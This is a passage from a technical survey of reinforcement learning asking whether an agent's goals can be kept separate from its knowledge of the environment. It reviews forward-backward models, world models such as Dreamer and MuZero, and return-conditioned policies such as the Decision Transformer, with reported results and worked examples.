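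Data quality also matters. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that in a maze, the method's predicted values rose as the dataset got smaller and lower in quality, while its policies earned little reward.

### Meta Motivo and its successors

The largest test so far used a simulated human body with 69 controls. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) trained a forward-backward model, Meta Motivo, to move it. They also trained the model's policies to move like the people in about 29 hours of motion-capture recordings, which had no reward or action labels.

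They tested it on 45 reward functions (such as jumping or moving forward), 50 poses, and recorded motions it had to follow. For comparison, they trained separate agents from scratch for each reward, pose and motion.

| Test | Meta Motivo, 25 million parameters | Meta Motivo, 288 million parameters | Agents trained for each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return on 45 rewards | 152 | 180 | 250 |
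| Success at reaching 50 poses | 48% | 66% | 98% |
| Success at following new motions | 83% | 84% | 94% |

Averaged task by task, the smaller model earned 61% of the specialists' return on the reward tasks, and the larger one 72%. Fifty human judges rated the smaller model more favorably, finding that it solved these tasks about as often as the specialists did. They judged Meta Motivo's movement more natural in 83% of cases, and the specialists' in 4%. Meta Motivo did badly on movements very different from those in its recordings, especially movements on the ground.

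To make the movement natural, training pushes the policy to raise F·z plus a second score for resembling the recordings, and the second score applies whatever z is. Tirinzoni and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since people rarely specify everything they want in a reward function. But it also makes the goal less separable from knowledge, because part of what the agent pursues is built into the policy's weights, and choosing another z can't remove it.

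*BFM-Zero* (Li et al., 2026) brought the approach to a physical robot, the Unitree G1, by varying the simulated physics during training and giving the networks the robot's recent history. With a single set of network weights, the robot can follow motions, reach poses and maximise rewards.

BFM-Zero observes only the robot's own body, so its features can't express a reward for kicking a box, just as in the example of the reward for visiting the lake. *InterEvolve* (2026) adds the position and movement of objects to the observations and trains new parts of the network on recordings of people handling things. After that training, a new reward defined by a short program, such as one for a foot striking a box, requires only a new z. *I-BFM* (2026) also adds objects and contacts. Both agents needed new knowledge before they could accept the new kind of goal.

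### Predictions with a goal inside them

Barreto and colleagues say that successor features decouple the environment's dynamics from its rewards, so that an agent has to relearn only the part that changed. For a fixed library of policies, this holds up very well when the rewards change, because a new w leaves every stored ψ as it was, and anyone can read the goal off the weights. The claim is weaker when the dynamics change. Barreto and colleagues note that ψ summarises what happens under one policy, so it doesn't contain the dynamics themselves. If a fence goes up in front of the coins, the agent has to relearn ψ for every policy that went that way, whereas the planner in the ring corrected two transitions.

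The forward network also takes the goal as an input. If the agent takes the anticlockwise step from room 0 again, but with room 1 as the goal, then z = (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0). The agent will turn round in room 5 and come back, so F is now (0.9, 8.1, 0, 0, 0, 1). The predicted time in room 4 has dropped from 0.9 to 0, although the room, the action and the layout are the same as before. This is because F predicts what this agent will do with this goal, which depends only partly on the layout. Training therefore needs task vectors but no real rewards, which is why *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls it "pseudo reward-free".

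This dependence also makes training harder. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, describe it as circular, because F has to predict where the policy leads, while the policy is whatever F rates highest. In a toy world with three states, the method had not converged on the right answer after 100,000 training steps. They also prove that a perfect representation needs at least as many numbers as there are state-action pairs, which is infinitely many in a continuous world. With fewer, some reward functions produce arbitrarily large errors.

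So they took z out of the forward network. Their version predicts where the behaviour in the training data leads, and the agent uses z only afterwards, when it scores its actions. In the toy world, the new version's errors were about 100,000 times smaller. It scored higher than the original in eight of ten benchmark domains, though often only slightly. The average score rose from 246 to 645 on a four-legged robot but fell from 400 to 379 on a two-legged walker.

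This is decent evidence that a predictor can work without being given the goal. But its predictions still reflect the behavior of whoever collected the data, as those of the contrastive critics described earlier do, so it does not yet model the world alone. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their agent makes only one step of improvement on that behavior, which may not be enough for some tasks.

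The features themselves seem easier to separate from goals. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) obtained competitive features by training a network only to predict its own encoding of the next state, with a constraint that keeps the encodings from becoming alike.

Touati and Ollivier acknowledge that their vectors lose information, and that the agent treats any part of a reward uncorrelated with B as zero. They suggest using longer vectors, building the variables that matter into B, or fine-tuning on the actual reward. In *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025), Ollivier adds that designers who know which tasks are likely should choose features for those tasks, and that there is no particular reason for forward-backward features to be optimal in that case. Some goals, such as spending equal time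 in each room, are not sums of rewards. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) extends the method to such goals.

Touati and Ollivier argue that including z in the forward network saves planning. They wanted an object that stores the solutions to all planning problems in an environment, and a solution has to depend on the problem. An agent that stores only the immediate result of each action needs no goal in its predictions, but it must plan again for every new reward, and its errors can build up over long sequences. In the humanoid tests, a planner that Tirinzoni and colleagues supplied with the true simulator earned about 18% more reward than the smaller Meta Motivo, but took at least 30 minutes to produce ten seconds of movement. Meta Motivo took 12 seconds, most of it spent turning the reward into z.

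## Learned world models with replaceable reward predictors

The predictions of successor features and forward networks depend on what the agent pursues, but a world model that predicts one step at a time can avoid this problem. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) gives the usual argument for building agents around such a model, which is that designers can change the reward and reuse the model.

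The planner in the ring worked this way, but it was given the rooms as states. An agent that sees through a camera has to learn its own description of the world, and the reward can influence what that description includes.

### How Dreamer learns from imagined experience

Dreamer is a family of agents that learn to act mostly inside their own world models. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version, DreamerV3. With the same training settings throughout, it outperformed specialised algorithms across more than 150 tasks, though it trained a new network for each task. It was also the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft without learning from human recordings or a graded series of easier tasks.

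The agent compresses each image x into a short code z and keeps a memory h of what came before. Together, h and z make up its *latent state*, which every other part of the agent uses as input instead of the image.

| Part | Input | Output | If only the reward changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence model | previous h, z and action | new memory h | can stay |
| Encoder | h and the image x | code z | can stay |
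| Dynamics predictor | h | a guess at z without the image | can stay |
| Decoder | h and z | a reconstruction of the image | can stay |
| Continuation predictor | h and z | whether the episode goes on | must change if the new task ends differently |
| Reward predictor | h and z | the reward | must change |
| Critic | h and z | the expected return | must change |
| Actor | h and z | an action | must change |

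The agent practises by simulating what would follow from a moment in its stored experience. At each step, the actor picks an action, the sequence model updates the memory, and the dynamics predictor predicts the next code, since there is no new image to encode. The reward predictor then assigns a reward to the simulated state. The rollout lasts up to 16 steps, and the critic estimates the return beyond that. The actor learns to choose actions that lead to higher simulated returns.

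Suppose the reward in the ring moves from room 2 to room 5. The agent needs some examples of the new reward to retrain its reward predictor. The critic and actor can then retrain entirely on experience simulated by the world model.

However, replacing only the reward predictor would not change how a trained agent behaves. When DreamerV3 acts in the real environment, its actor picks actions directly from the latent state, without planning ahead or using the reward predictor. The old goal is still in the actor's weights, so the agent would keep walking to room 2 until the actor was retrained. Unlike the goal slot from the first section, the reward predictor affects behaviour only through training.

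### Rewards can shape the latent state

The parts of the world model train together on a single loss, which is the sum of the errors in predicting images, rewards, the end of the episode and the next code. Training adjusts each weight according to its effect on the loss (the gradient), so an error in the predicted reward changes the encoder and the sequence model as well as the reward predictor. Over time, the latent state could come to hold mostly information that helps predict one particular reward, and a new reward predictor would then have little useful information.

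Hafner and colleagues tested whether DreamerV3 depends more on learning its latent state from images or from rewards and values. On 14 tasks, they trained one version in which errors about rewards and values could not change the latent state, and another in which errors about images could not. Performance depended mainly on learning from images. This is encouraging for reuse because a latent state that can reconstruct the image probably contains facts that other goals would need. But they tested these agents only on the original tasks.

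Dreamer 4 (2025), a later version that learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft from recordings alone, more deliberately keeps the task out of its predictions of the future. Its network has extra slots that receive the task and produce the actions and the predicted reward. These slots can read from the rest of the network, which cannot read from them, so the task can affect the predicted future only through the agent's actions.

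### Exploring before there is a task

Plan2Explore tests the reuse argument directly, by having an agent learn its world model before anyone specifies a task. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, started from an earlier Dreamer and replaced the task reward with a reward for novelty. Five small networks each predict the encoding of the next image, and the reward is the variance of their predictions:

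D(s, a) = Var(μ₁(s, a), …, μ₅(s, a))

The networks' predictions differ for actions the agent has rarely tried, so the agent seeks those out. Once it has enough examples, the predictions converge and the reward disappears, even when the outcome is random, because all five networks settle on the average outcome. An agent that sought out large prediction errors might watch a flickering screen forever, because its errors would stay large.

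After exploration, the researchers supplied a reward function and used it to label the stored experience. They then trained a new reward predictor on these labels, and a new actor and critic on trajectories predicted by the world model. The agent took no further steps in the environment before it was tested.

On 20 simulated control tasks, each with a maximum score of 1,000, Plan2Explore averaged 564 after 3.5 million steps of exploration. A Dreamer agent that had received the task's reward throughout averaged 695, and a model trained on random actions led to an average of 342. The results varied a lot between tasks:

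| Task | Plan2Explore | Dreamer with the reward throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker, walking | 911 | 966 |
| Cheetah, running | 784 | 889 |
| One-legged hopper, hopping | 433 | 337 |
| Arm, reaching a small target | 67 | 438 |
| Four-legged robot, walking | 183 | 921 |

A little practice at the task helped. In a second test on eight tasks, the agent explored for a million steps and then practised each task for 150,000 steps. It averaged 644, compared with 700 for Dreamer.

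Sekar and colleagues also reversed the experiment. They trained a Dreamer agent only to make the cheetah run forward, then used its experience for three new tasks: running backward, flipping forward and flipping backward. The agent did about as badly as one that had explored at random, even at running backward, while Plan2Explore did well on all three. The body, the physics and the basic design of the world model were the same in every case.

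The most likely reason is that an agent that only runs forward rarely experiences anything else. The reward could also have narrowed the latent state, and the experiment does not show which explanation is right. Either way, replacing the forward-running agent's reward predictor was not enough.

### MuZero models only what affects reward

MuZero, which reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi, takes the opposite approach to its latent state. It has no decoder and never tries to reconstruct what it observes. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, describe its three functions. One encodes the observation as a latent state, one predicts the next latent state and the reward for an action, and one predicts a policy and a value from a latent state. During training, the model follows a recorded sequence of actions for several steps, and at each step the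 loss has three terms:

loss = error in the reward + error in the policy + error in the value

MuZero's latent state doesn't have to resemble the board or the screen. Suppose the ring has a lamp that the agent can switch on by stopping in room 4, and the only reward is for entering room 2. The lamp doesn't affect reward, so MuZero's model can ignore it. If it does, and designers later reward the agent for having the lamp on, the latent state will contain no information about the lamp for a new reward predictor to use.

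The theory behind this design is called *value equivalence*. For a policy π and any function v that assigns numbers to states, the one-step update is

(T_π v)(s) = E[r + γ v(s′)]

where the average is over the actions π might take in s and their results. A model is value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if it gives the same updates as the real environment for all of them. It may be wrong about everything else. A model that gets the value of every deterministic policy right is good enough for optimal planning, and a simplified version of MuZero's loss puts a limit on how far the model can be from value equivalence.

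The guarantee depends heavily on which policies are in the set. If the only policy is "always step clockwise", the update never involves an anticlockwise step, so a model that is wrong about every anticlockwise step in the ring is still value equivalent. MuZero's training data come from its own past policies, so He and colleagues suspected that its model would be unreliable for other policies.

They trained 30 agents on balancing a pole, 30 on landing a spacecraft and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the rewards each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the environment gave. The models were generally not accurate enough to evaluate policies, and they became less accurate the more a policy differed from the one that had collected the data. This limited how much MuZero could improve by planning.

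MuZero plays well anyway, partly because its search mostly avoids unfamiliar actions. It explores possible futures with Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly picks the action with the highest score

Q(z, a) + c · π(a | z) · √N(z) / (1 + N(z, a))

Q is the action's estimated value, N(z) is the number of visits to latent state z, N(z, a) is the number of those visits in which the search tried action a, and c sets the weight of the second term. The policy network's preference π(a | z) steers the search towards actions the agent already favours, which are also the ones its model predicts most accurately. Planning raised the agents' scores throughout training, though some of the gain may have come from the value network, which evaluates the states where the search stops.

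This arrangement is poorly suited to a new goal. If MuZero's reward predictor were replaced, the search would use the new rewards immediately, whereas Dreamer's actor would have to be retrained first. But the old policy network would still guide MuZero's search, and the old value network would still estimate the value of the states where it ended. Even if both were replaced, a new goal usually requires a policy unlike the old one, and He and colleagues found the model least reliable for such policies.

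### One model for many tasks

Training on many tasks does not necessarily solve this, even though the model then has to serve many rewards. TD-MPC2, an agent from 2024, learned 80 simulated control tasks with a single set of weights. *Multitask Adaptation of World Model with Capabilities Retention* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a learned embedding for each task tells the network which task it is doing. The encoder and dynamics model receive this embedding, as do the reward predictor, actor and value function.

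The dynamics model needs an input like the task embedding because the tasks involve bodies that move differently, such as a robot arm and a walker. But tasks with the same body also have separate embeddings, so the network can learn slightly different physics for walking and running. Changing the embedding therefore changes both the goal and the predicted physics.

Shen and colleagues tried to separate goals from knowledge of the dynamics. They started with a model trained on 70 tasks and added ten new ones. For each new task, the agent first acted briefly at random. The method then found which of the 70 old task embeddings made the dynamics model predict this experience best, and gave that embedding to the encoder and dynamics model. It separately found the embedding that gave the smallest errors in rewards and values, and gave that one to the reward predictor, actor and value function.

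In the reported run, the method chose different source tasks for dynamics and control on seven of the ten tasks. To make a walker run, it took the dynamics embedding from walking backward and the control embedding from running backward. For locking a door, it took the dynamics embedding from a basketball task and the control embedding from opening a drawer. After further training, agents that started with two embeddings averaged 73 on the new tasks. Agents that used the dynamics embedding for both purposes averaged 71, and those that used the control embedding for both averaged 66. Scores varied by several points between runs, so the gap between 73 and 71 may be chance. These results are modest evidence that each embedding mixes information about dynamics and control that is better chosen separately.

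Training on new tasks can also damage what a shared network has already learned. Ordinary retraining on the ten tasks left the model with 35% of its earlier performance on the other 70. Shen and colleagues kept 94% by training each component to reproduce its original outputs on stored examples and limiting how the weights could change.

Pu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *One Model for All Tasks*, found that tasks can interfere even when a network learns them all at once. They trained UniZero, a transformer-based agent that plans similarly to MuZero, on eight Atari games. It quickly mastered Pong, but on the more complex Seaquest it improved for a while before its performance collapsed. At the same time, the share of inactive neurons jumped and the values in its latent state grew out of control.

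Pu and colleagues attribute the collapse to conflicting gradients. Two games conflict when the cosine of the angle between their gradients is negative, since a weight change that helps one then hurts the other. Simple games that train quickly can also dominate training at the expense of harder ones. Giving the network a task embedding sped up early learning on the simple games but didn't prevent the collapse. A *mixture of experts* worked much better. It replaces part of each layer with several smaller networks and sends each input to only a few of them. The resulting agent performed about as well as separate agents trained on single tasks.

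*Mixture-of-World Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the model further. Groups of similar tasks have their own encoders, reward predictors and critics, and the task embedding determines which dynamics networks are used. An extra loss trains the model's hidden state to encode which task the agent is doing. A single agent of this kind averaged 110% of human performance on 26 Atari games, compared with 114% for 26 separate networks with twice as many parameters in total.

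These successes came from sharing less across tasks and putting more information about the task into the world model. But Atari games differ in their rules and graphics as well as their goals, so a model of Pong is of little use for Seaquest. Conflict between Atari games is therefore little evidence of how several goals interact in the same world. In that setting, Andrychowicz and colleagues found that training on many goals made learning faster.

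### Pushing a block, then avoiding it

The AnyGoal benchmark changes the goal but keeps the environment the same. Nam and colleagues trained world models on recordings of experts doing four tasks, then tested them on eight variants. In one task, Push-T, the experts push a T-shaped block into a fixed position. In its variant Avoid-T, the agent must go to a corner without touching the block.

These world models take recent observations and an action and predict what comes next. They don't predict rewards, and they never receive a goal. A separate planner tries 300 action sequences in the model, keeps the 30 whose predicted endpoints are closest to the target, generates new sequences around those, and repeats this 30 times.

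Nam and colleagues checked that the agent's positions, the block's positions and angles, and the actions in the variants each fell within the range of the original recordings. The variants differ from the recordings in how they combine these elements. In Push-T, for instance, an expert far from the block nearly always moves towards it, so the recordings contain few examples of moving away.

This leaves the model a shortcut. Let T(s′ | s, a) be the true dynamics and π(a | s) the expert's policy. Averaged over the expert's actions, the recordings show

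T^π(s′ | s) = ∫ T(s′ | s, a) π(a | s) da

which is what usually happens next when the expert is in charge. The model should learn T. But where the expert nearly always does the same thing, it can fit the recordings just as well with

T̂(s′ | s, a) ≈ T^π(s′ | s)

The right-hand side does not depend on the action a. If the expert in the ring always walks clockwise from room 0 to room 2, a model can learn this habit instead of the effects of actions, and predict "room 1" for every action in room 0 without making an error in training. When a planner that needs to reach room 5 uses the model to evaluate the anticlockwise step, the model still predicts "room 1".

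Nam and colleagues also trained predictors that received the true positions and angles instead of images, to find out whether failures came from the dynamics or from the image encoding. The table gives the planner's success rate with two of the five image-based models and with a true-state predictor of the same basic design.

| Task | Kind | LeWorldModel (images) | Sensorimotor World Model (images) | Predictor with true states |
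|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom: go through a gap to a target | original | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| Follow a triangular route | free space | 81% | 100% | 100% |
| Push-T | original | 85% | 85% | 93% |
| Avoid-T | free space | 27% | 85% | 100% |
| Stack the block crosswise on the target | contact | 46% | 32% | 71% |
| Push the block away from the target | contact | 57% | 51% | 81% |
| Insert a peg | original | 27% | 70% | 74% |
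| Move round the box without touching the peg | free space | 28% | 74% | 92% |
| Pull the peg out | contact | 6% | 24% | 17% |
| Move a cube | original | 31% | 73% | 30% |
| Move the gripper without the cube | free space | 7% | 75% | 95% |
| Grip the cube by its edges | contact | 27% | 52% | 19% |

With the true states, the predictor scored at least as well as on the original task in all four free-space variants, and worse in all four that required contact. Two other true-state predictors showed the same pattern. The free-space scores slightly overstate the predictor's quality, because moving a gripper through empty space is easier than moving a cube with it. On the gripper variant, the predictor's error was 14 times higher than on the original task, yet the planner's success rate tripled, because a planner needs only one sequence of actions that works and there are many in free space.

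The model handled contact less well. When the task was to stack the block, its prediction error over five steps was 476 times higher than in Push-T. The ratio is large partly because the Push-T error was very small, but the planner's success still fell from 93% to 71%.

The models that worked from images had more trouble. LeWorldModel dropped from 85% on Push-T to 27% on Avoid-T, and a third model fell from 74% to 11%. The experts' habits can't fully explain this, because the true-state predictor learned from the same recordings and succeeded every time. Familiar positions can combine into unfamiliar images, and Nam and colleagues think the encoders failed to represent some of these correctly. The Sensorimotor World Model stayed at 85%. It is also trained to predict which action led from one latent state to the next, so the latent state must capture what actions change. This may explain its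 success on Avoid-T, although it did badly at stacking the block.

Accurate prediction didn't guarantee good planning either. On the triangular route, where every image looked familiar, the DriftWorld model's prediction error fell to about 1% of its original level, but its planner's success rate also fell, from 90% to 73%.

Nam and colleagues then looked for the shortcut itself. They held the state s fixed, replaced the recorded action a with each of a set A of alternatives, and measured how much the model's internal representation φ changed:

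S(s) = (1/|A|) Σ ‖φ(s, a) − φ(s, a′)‖, summed over the alternatives a′ in A

A model that ignores the action would have a sensitivity of 0. In all four environments, sensitivity was lower where the experts' goal left them little choice of action, such as far from the block in Push-T. This is consistent with the shortcut, but low sensitivity doesn't always mean the model is wrong. An agent pressed into a corner stays put whichever wall it pushes against, so a correct model would also be insensitive to the action there.

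### When a separate model has separate contents

The AnyGoal models had no reward predictor, critic or goal input, but the experts' goal still affected their predictions through the recordings, because it had determined which actions the experts took in which situations. The cheetah that ran forward had the same problem with data it had collected itself. A stricter test of separation is whether the model would make the same predictions if the agent had trained for a different goal. MuZero's model fails this test by design, and TD-MPC2's can fail it whenever two tasks share a body but not an embedding.

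Plan2Explore comes closest to meeting it, because seeking novelty leads an agent to try many actions in many situations. But no agent can try everything, and Plan2Explore's low scores with the four-legged robot suggest that exploration misses things that matter.

Nam and colleagues argue that an agent may not have to try every combination of hand and block positions. In free space, where the hand goes next depends on its position and the action, not on where the block is. A model that has learned this rule can apply it wherever the block is, even in combinations it has never encountered. During contact, the result of a push also depends on how the hand and the block meet, so the model needs experience of many more combinations. Nam and colleagues add that good coverage doesn't ensure that a network will learn such rules, since other rules may fit the same data.

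If a model does find them, its knowledge is easy to share between goals. A Dreamer agent that discovers a closed passage in the ring can correct its dynamics model once, then retrain an actor in imagination for any goal.

The extra exploration and detail that a reusable world model requires are useful only if somebody later changes the goal, so designers who care about only one task have little reason to include them. He and colleagues point out that predicting whole images takes a large network, much of which is spent on details that don't affect the task. MuZero skips those details and still plays Go at a superhuman level. Its model would be useless for a different game on the same board, but that doesn't make it worse at Go.

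## Policies conditioned on the reward to be obtained

Dreamer and MuZero predict reward and then choose actions that should bring more of it. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) proposed the reverse, a policy that takes an amount of reward as input and outputs an action that should lead to that amount. This input works much like a goal, since anyone can change it between attempts without changing the network. However, it only sets how much reward to seek, and what earns reward is already fixed.

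### Upside-down reinforcement learning

The input, called a command, consists of a desired return dʳ and a number of steps dʰ in which to collect it. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, define the policy by counting. Of all the recorded stretches of experience that began in state s, lasted dʰ steps and earned dʳ, they take the share that began with action a:

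B(a | s, dʳ, dʰ) = N(s, a, dʳ, dʰ) / N(s, dʳ, dʰ)

Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for entering room 2 of the ring, and the log contains 20 stretches that started in room 0, lasted four steps and ended with a total reward of 1. If 15 of them began clockwise and 5 anticlockwise, an agent given the command "1 in four steps" goes clockwise 75% of the time. Given the command "1 in two steps", it always goes clockwise, because going anticlockwise takes more than two steps.

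Most commands have no exact match in the log, so a neural network learns the function. Training picks two moments in a recorded episode and adds up the reward between them. The network learns, by ordinary supervised learning, to predict the action recorded at the first moment from the state, that reward and the number of steps between them. Hindsight Experience Replay labels an attempt with the place it reached, whereas here the label is the reward it earned. Schmidhuber points out that an episode of 1,000 steps contains about half a million pairs of moments, each a training example.

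The command changes as the agent acts. If an agent starts with a command for 3 points in ten steps and earns 1 point in the first four, the command becomes 2 points in the remaining six.

The network can also learn from low-reward episodes, because they are examples of how to earn a low reward. To get high scores, Srivastava and colleagues kept only the best episodes in memory and issued commands for slightly more reward than those episodes had earned on average. On a moon-landing task, upside-down reinforcement learning did about as well as one standard algorithm and worse than another, and on a game of dodging fireballs it beat both. When the researchers withheld all reward until the end of each episode, the standard algorithms became unstable, slowed down or failed, while upside-down reinforcement learning kept much of its performance.

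*All You Need Is Supervised Learning* (2022) notes that with an empty command, the method reduces to imitating whatever is in the recordings. Only the command makes such an agent more than an imitator, so it matters a lot whether the network's actions depend on it.

### The Decision Transformer

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, applied the idea to a transformer, the architecture behind language models. They write an episode as a sequence, much like a sentence:

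R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, …

R̂ is the *return-to-go*, the reward still to come in the episode. The network receives the last few dozen steps and predicts the next action. It learns from a fixed set of recordings, without acting in the environment during training. When it is run, the user sets the first R̂, and the program subtracts each reward from it as the reward arrives.

On nine sets of recordings of simulated walking and running, the Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 on a scale where an expert scores 100, while conservative Q-learning, a strong method that learns values from recordings, averaged 63.9. In another test, the agent had to pick up a key in one room, cross a second room, and open a door in a third. After training on 10,000 episodes of random actions, the Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time and conservative Q-learning 13.3%.

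Chen and colleagues tested whether asking the Decision Transformer for a high return only makes it copy the best recorded episodes. They trained other networks simply to imitate the top 10% of episodes. These imitators matched the Decision Transformer when data was plentiful but did much worse when it was scarce, scoring 28.5 on the Atari game Breakout against its 267.5. The Decision Transformer apparently learned things from low-return episodes that helped it earn high returns.

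The transformer itself seems less important than the training method. In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) cite a finding by Emmons and colleagues that most tasks don't require a transformer, and that a well-regularised two-layer network can outperform transformers while using a fraction of the compute. Atari may be an exception, because the Decision Transformer's Breakout score fell to 73.9 when it received only the current step.

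A larger version from 2022, the Multi-Game Decision Transformer, plays dozens of Atari games with one set of weights. What earns reward differs between games, but the screen shows which game is being played, so the return input still specifies only how much reward to obtain.

### Do agents deliver what is requested?

In the first experiments, the returns agents obtained generally tracked the returns requested. Srivastava and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.98 between the two for one trained moon-landing agent. Most of its later training had used episodes near the maximum return, so it had retained the ability to score low from earlier training. Some other agents did not produce very low returns on command. Chen and colleagues found high correlations on every task they tried, with an almost perfect match on Pong and two of the running tasks. On Seaquest, they could request and obtain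 a higher return than any recorded episode had earned.

A correlation can be high even when the errors are large, though. If an agent delivers 60, 65 and 70 when asked for 10, 20 and 30, its returns correlate perfectly with the requests but miss each one by at least 40. Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, therefore measured the gap between the requested and delivered returns. They made seven evenly spaced requests within the range of the recorded returns and scaled the results so that the lowest request was 0 and the highest 100. On this scale, an agent that ignored the request and always delivered 50 would have an average error of about 29.

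| Recordings | Error of the Decision Transformer | Error of the Return-Aligned version |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged ant, from a whole training run | 23.2 | 3.5 |
| Cheetah, from a whole training run | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| Cheetah, from one mediocre policy | 36.9 | 36.3 |
| Hopper, from one mediocre policy | 16.3 | 6.5 |
| Pong | 20.4 | 10.4 |
| Seaquest | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Qbert | 184.1 | 40.7 |

By this measure, the Decision Transformer was sometimes worse than an agent that ignored its input. This is partly because the measure scales errors by how much returns vary across the recorded episodes. Episodes from a single policy all earn similar returns, so a small miss counts as a large error. But that can't explain the ant's results, because returns in its recordings varied widely. Its return-to-go fell at a nearly steady rate and ended far below zero for every request, so the agent kept collecting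 reward long after it had reached the requested return.

Tanaka and colleagues traced this to the transformer's attention, the weights that determine how much each item in the sequence contributes to the next layer. The weights add up to one, and in the first layer nearly all of the weight went to states, so little information about the requested return got through. They added two components to force it through. In the first, the states and actions draw information only from the returns. In the second, the return at each step rescales and shifts the state and action at that step. On the ant, the second component was more important, and using both worked best. The new design had smaller errors than the original on all sixteen datasets, although the improvement was negligible on the cheetah dataset from one mediocre policy.

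Srivastava and colleagues had similar trouble in 2019. They found it extremely difficult to train ordinary networks that received the command alongside the state, and got reliable results only after letting the command multiply the network's internal signals. A likely reason is that the state alone predicts the action fairly well in most recorded situations, so using the command improves the network's predictions only slightly, and the network may not learn to use it.

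### A gamble that always seems to win

Suppose an agent has two actions. The safe one always pays 1. The gamble pays 5 with probability 0.1 and −5 otherwise, so on average it pays 0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 5 = −4. The recordings come from an agent that gambled in a share q of its episodes. A policy that has learned them perfectly and receives a request for 5 will gamble with the probability given by Bayes' rule:

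P(gamble | 5) = P(5 | gamble) P(gamble) / P(5) = 0.1q / (0.1q + 0 × (1 − q)) = 1

When asked for a reward of 5, the network always gambles, and it loses 4 on average. This holds however rarely the recorded agent gambled, as long as it sometimes did (q > 0). The network has correctly learned that every episode that earned 5 included a gamble, but its training examples for this request leave out all the gambles that lost.

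A request for a return of 1 would have produced the safe action, but someone who wants as much reward as possible will ask for the highest return on record. Keeping only the best episodes in memory would make this worse, because the memory would fill with winning gambles.

Paster and colleagues give an example in which even the sensible request fails. Their safe action also gives a reward of 1, but one of the gambles, which loses 2.5 on average, sometimes gives exactly 1. Of the episodes with a reward of 1, a third came from this gamble. A policy conditioned on a reward of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time and averages 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2.5 = −0.17.

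More data does not help, because it only makes the network's estimate of these proportions more accurate. In a simplified version of the sliding puzzle 2048, which adds new tiles at random, Paster and colleagues increased the training data from 5% to 100% of five million steps without improving the return-conditioned agent. They prove that a policy of this kind can reliably achieve a goal only if

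P(next state | history) = P(next state | history, goal achieved)

so that learning that the goal was achieved reveals nothing about the environment's luck. For the gamble, the chance of winning is 0.1 on the left and 1 on the right.

When somebody raises the requested reward from 1 to 5, the agent starts to act as if gambles always won. This matters for whether goals and knowledge are separate, because the request was supposed to change only what the agent seeks, but it also changes the odds that the agent's choices imply.

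Their remedy, ESPER, replaces each episode's return with an average that luck doesn't affect. A network first sorts the episodes into groups. Training favours groups that help predict what the agent did, and penalises groups that help a second network predict how the environment responded. Winning and losing gambles then belong in the same group, because the agent did the same thing in both. ESPER then averages the returns in each group and trains the policy on these averages. In the invented example, safe episodes would be labelled 1 and all gambles −4, so the highest return in the relabelled data would be 1.

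In Paster and colleagues' own gambling task, the ordinary agent averaged −0.02 with its best request, while ESPER averaged 1.0. In 2048, where the aim was to make a 128 tile, the ordinary agent succeeded in 57% of games, conservative Q-learning in 70% and ESPER in 81%. But ESPER needs a reasonably good model of the environment, and its results can vary with the groups it forms.

Schmidhuber had suggested a similar approach for random environments, using the expected reward as the command. The problem did not show up in most of the early tests because Atari games and simulated walking involve very little chance.

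### Combining parts of different recordings

These agents can also fail when nothing is random. *Free from Bellman Completeness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) tested a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and place it in a tray. Some training recordings contained only the picking and earned no reward. Others began with the object already in the gripper and earned a reward of 1 if it ended up in the tray. The Decision Transformer never completed the whole task. No training episode that began with the object on the table earned a reward of 1, so the model had no examples linking that reward to picking the object up.

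A method that learns values does not have this difficulty in principle. The placing recordings teach it that holding the object is valuable, and it can pass that value back to the picking. (In practice, conservative Q-learning managed the whole task 22% of the time, with large differences between runs.)

Zhou and colleagues also built a maze in which the best route had to combine the beginning of one recorded route with the end of another. The Decision Transformer averaged 57.2, below the 71.8 earned by the best recorded episode. They prove that such failures can occur even if the environment is deterministic and the recordings include every action in every state.

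To fix this, they trained a one-step model of the environment and a second network that imitates the recorded behaviour. Running the two together produced imaginary episodes, some of which joined pieces of different recordings. They kept the episodes with a higher predicted return than any real one and trained a return-conditioned policy on them. This policy averaged 91.5 in the maze and completed the picking and placing task 48% of the time. So the recordings already contained the necessary knowledge, but the agent could only use it once it had a separate model of what actions do.

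An earlier result from Chen and colleagues seems to suggest the opposite. Their model found shortest paths through a small network of points after training only on random walks. But they had it generate the highest plausible return at each step, instead of subtracting rewards from a return requested at the start. This may have allowed it to switch between recorded walks.

### Requesting a better action

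The *advantage* of an action is the difference between its value and the average value of what the agent would do in that state:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

In *ACT*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2023) condition a transformer on advantages instead of returns. They first learn Q and V from the recorded data, then label each recorded action with its advantage, and train the policy to predict actions from the state, the history and this label. Another network estimates the highest advantage available in each state. The policy takes this estimate as input when the agent acts, so nobody has to choose a target by hand.

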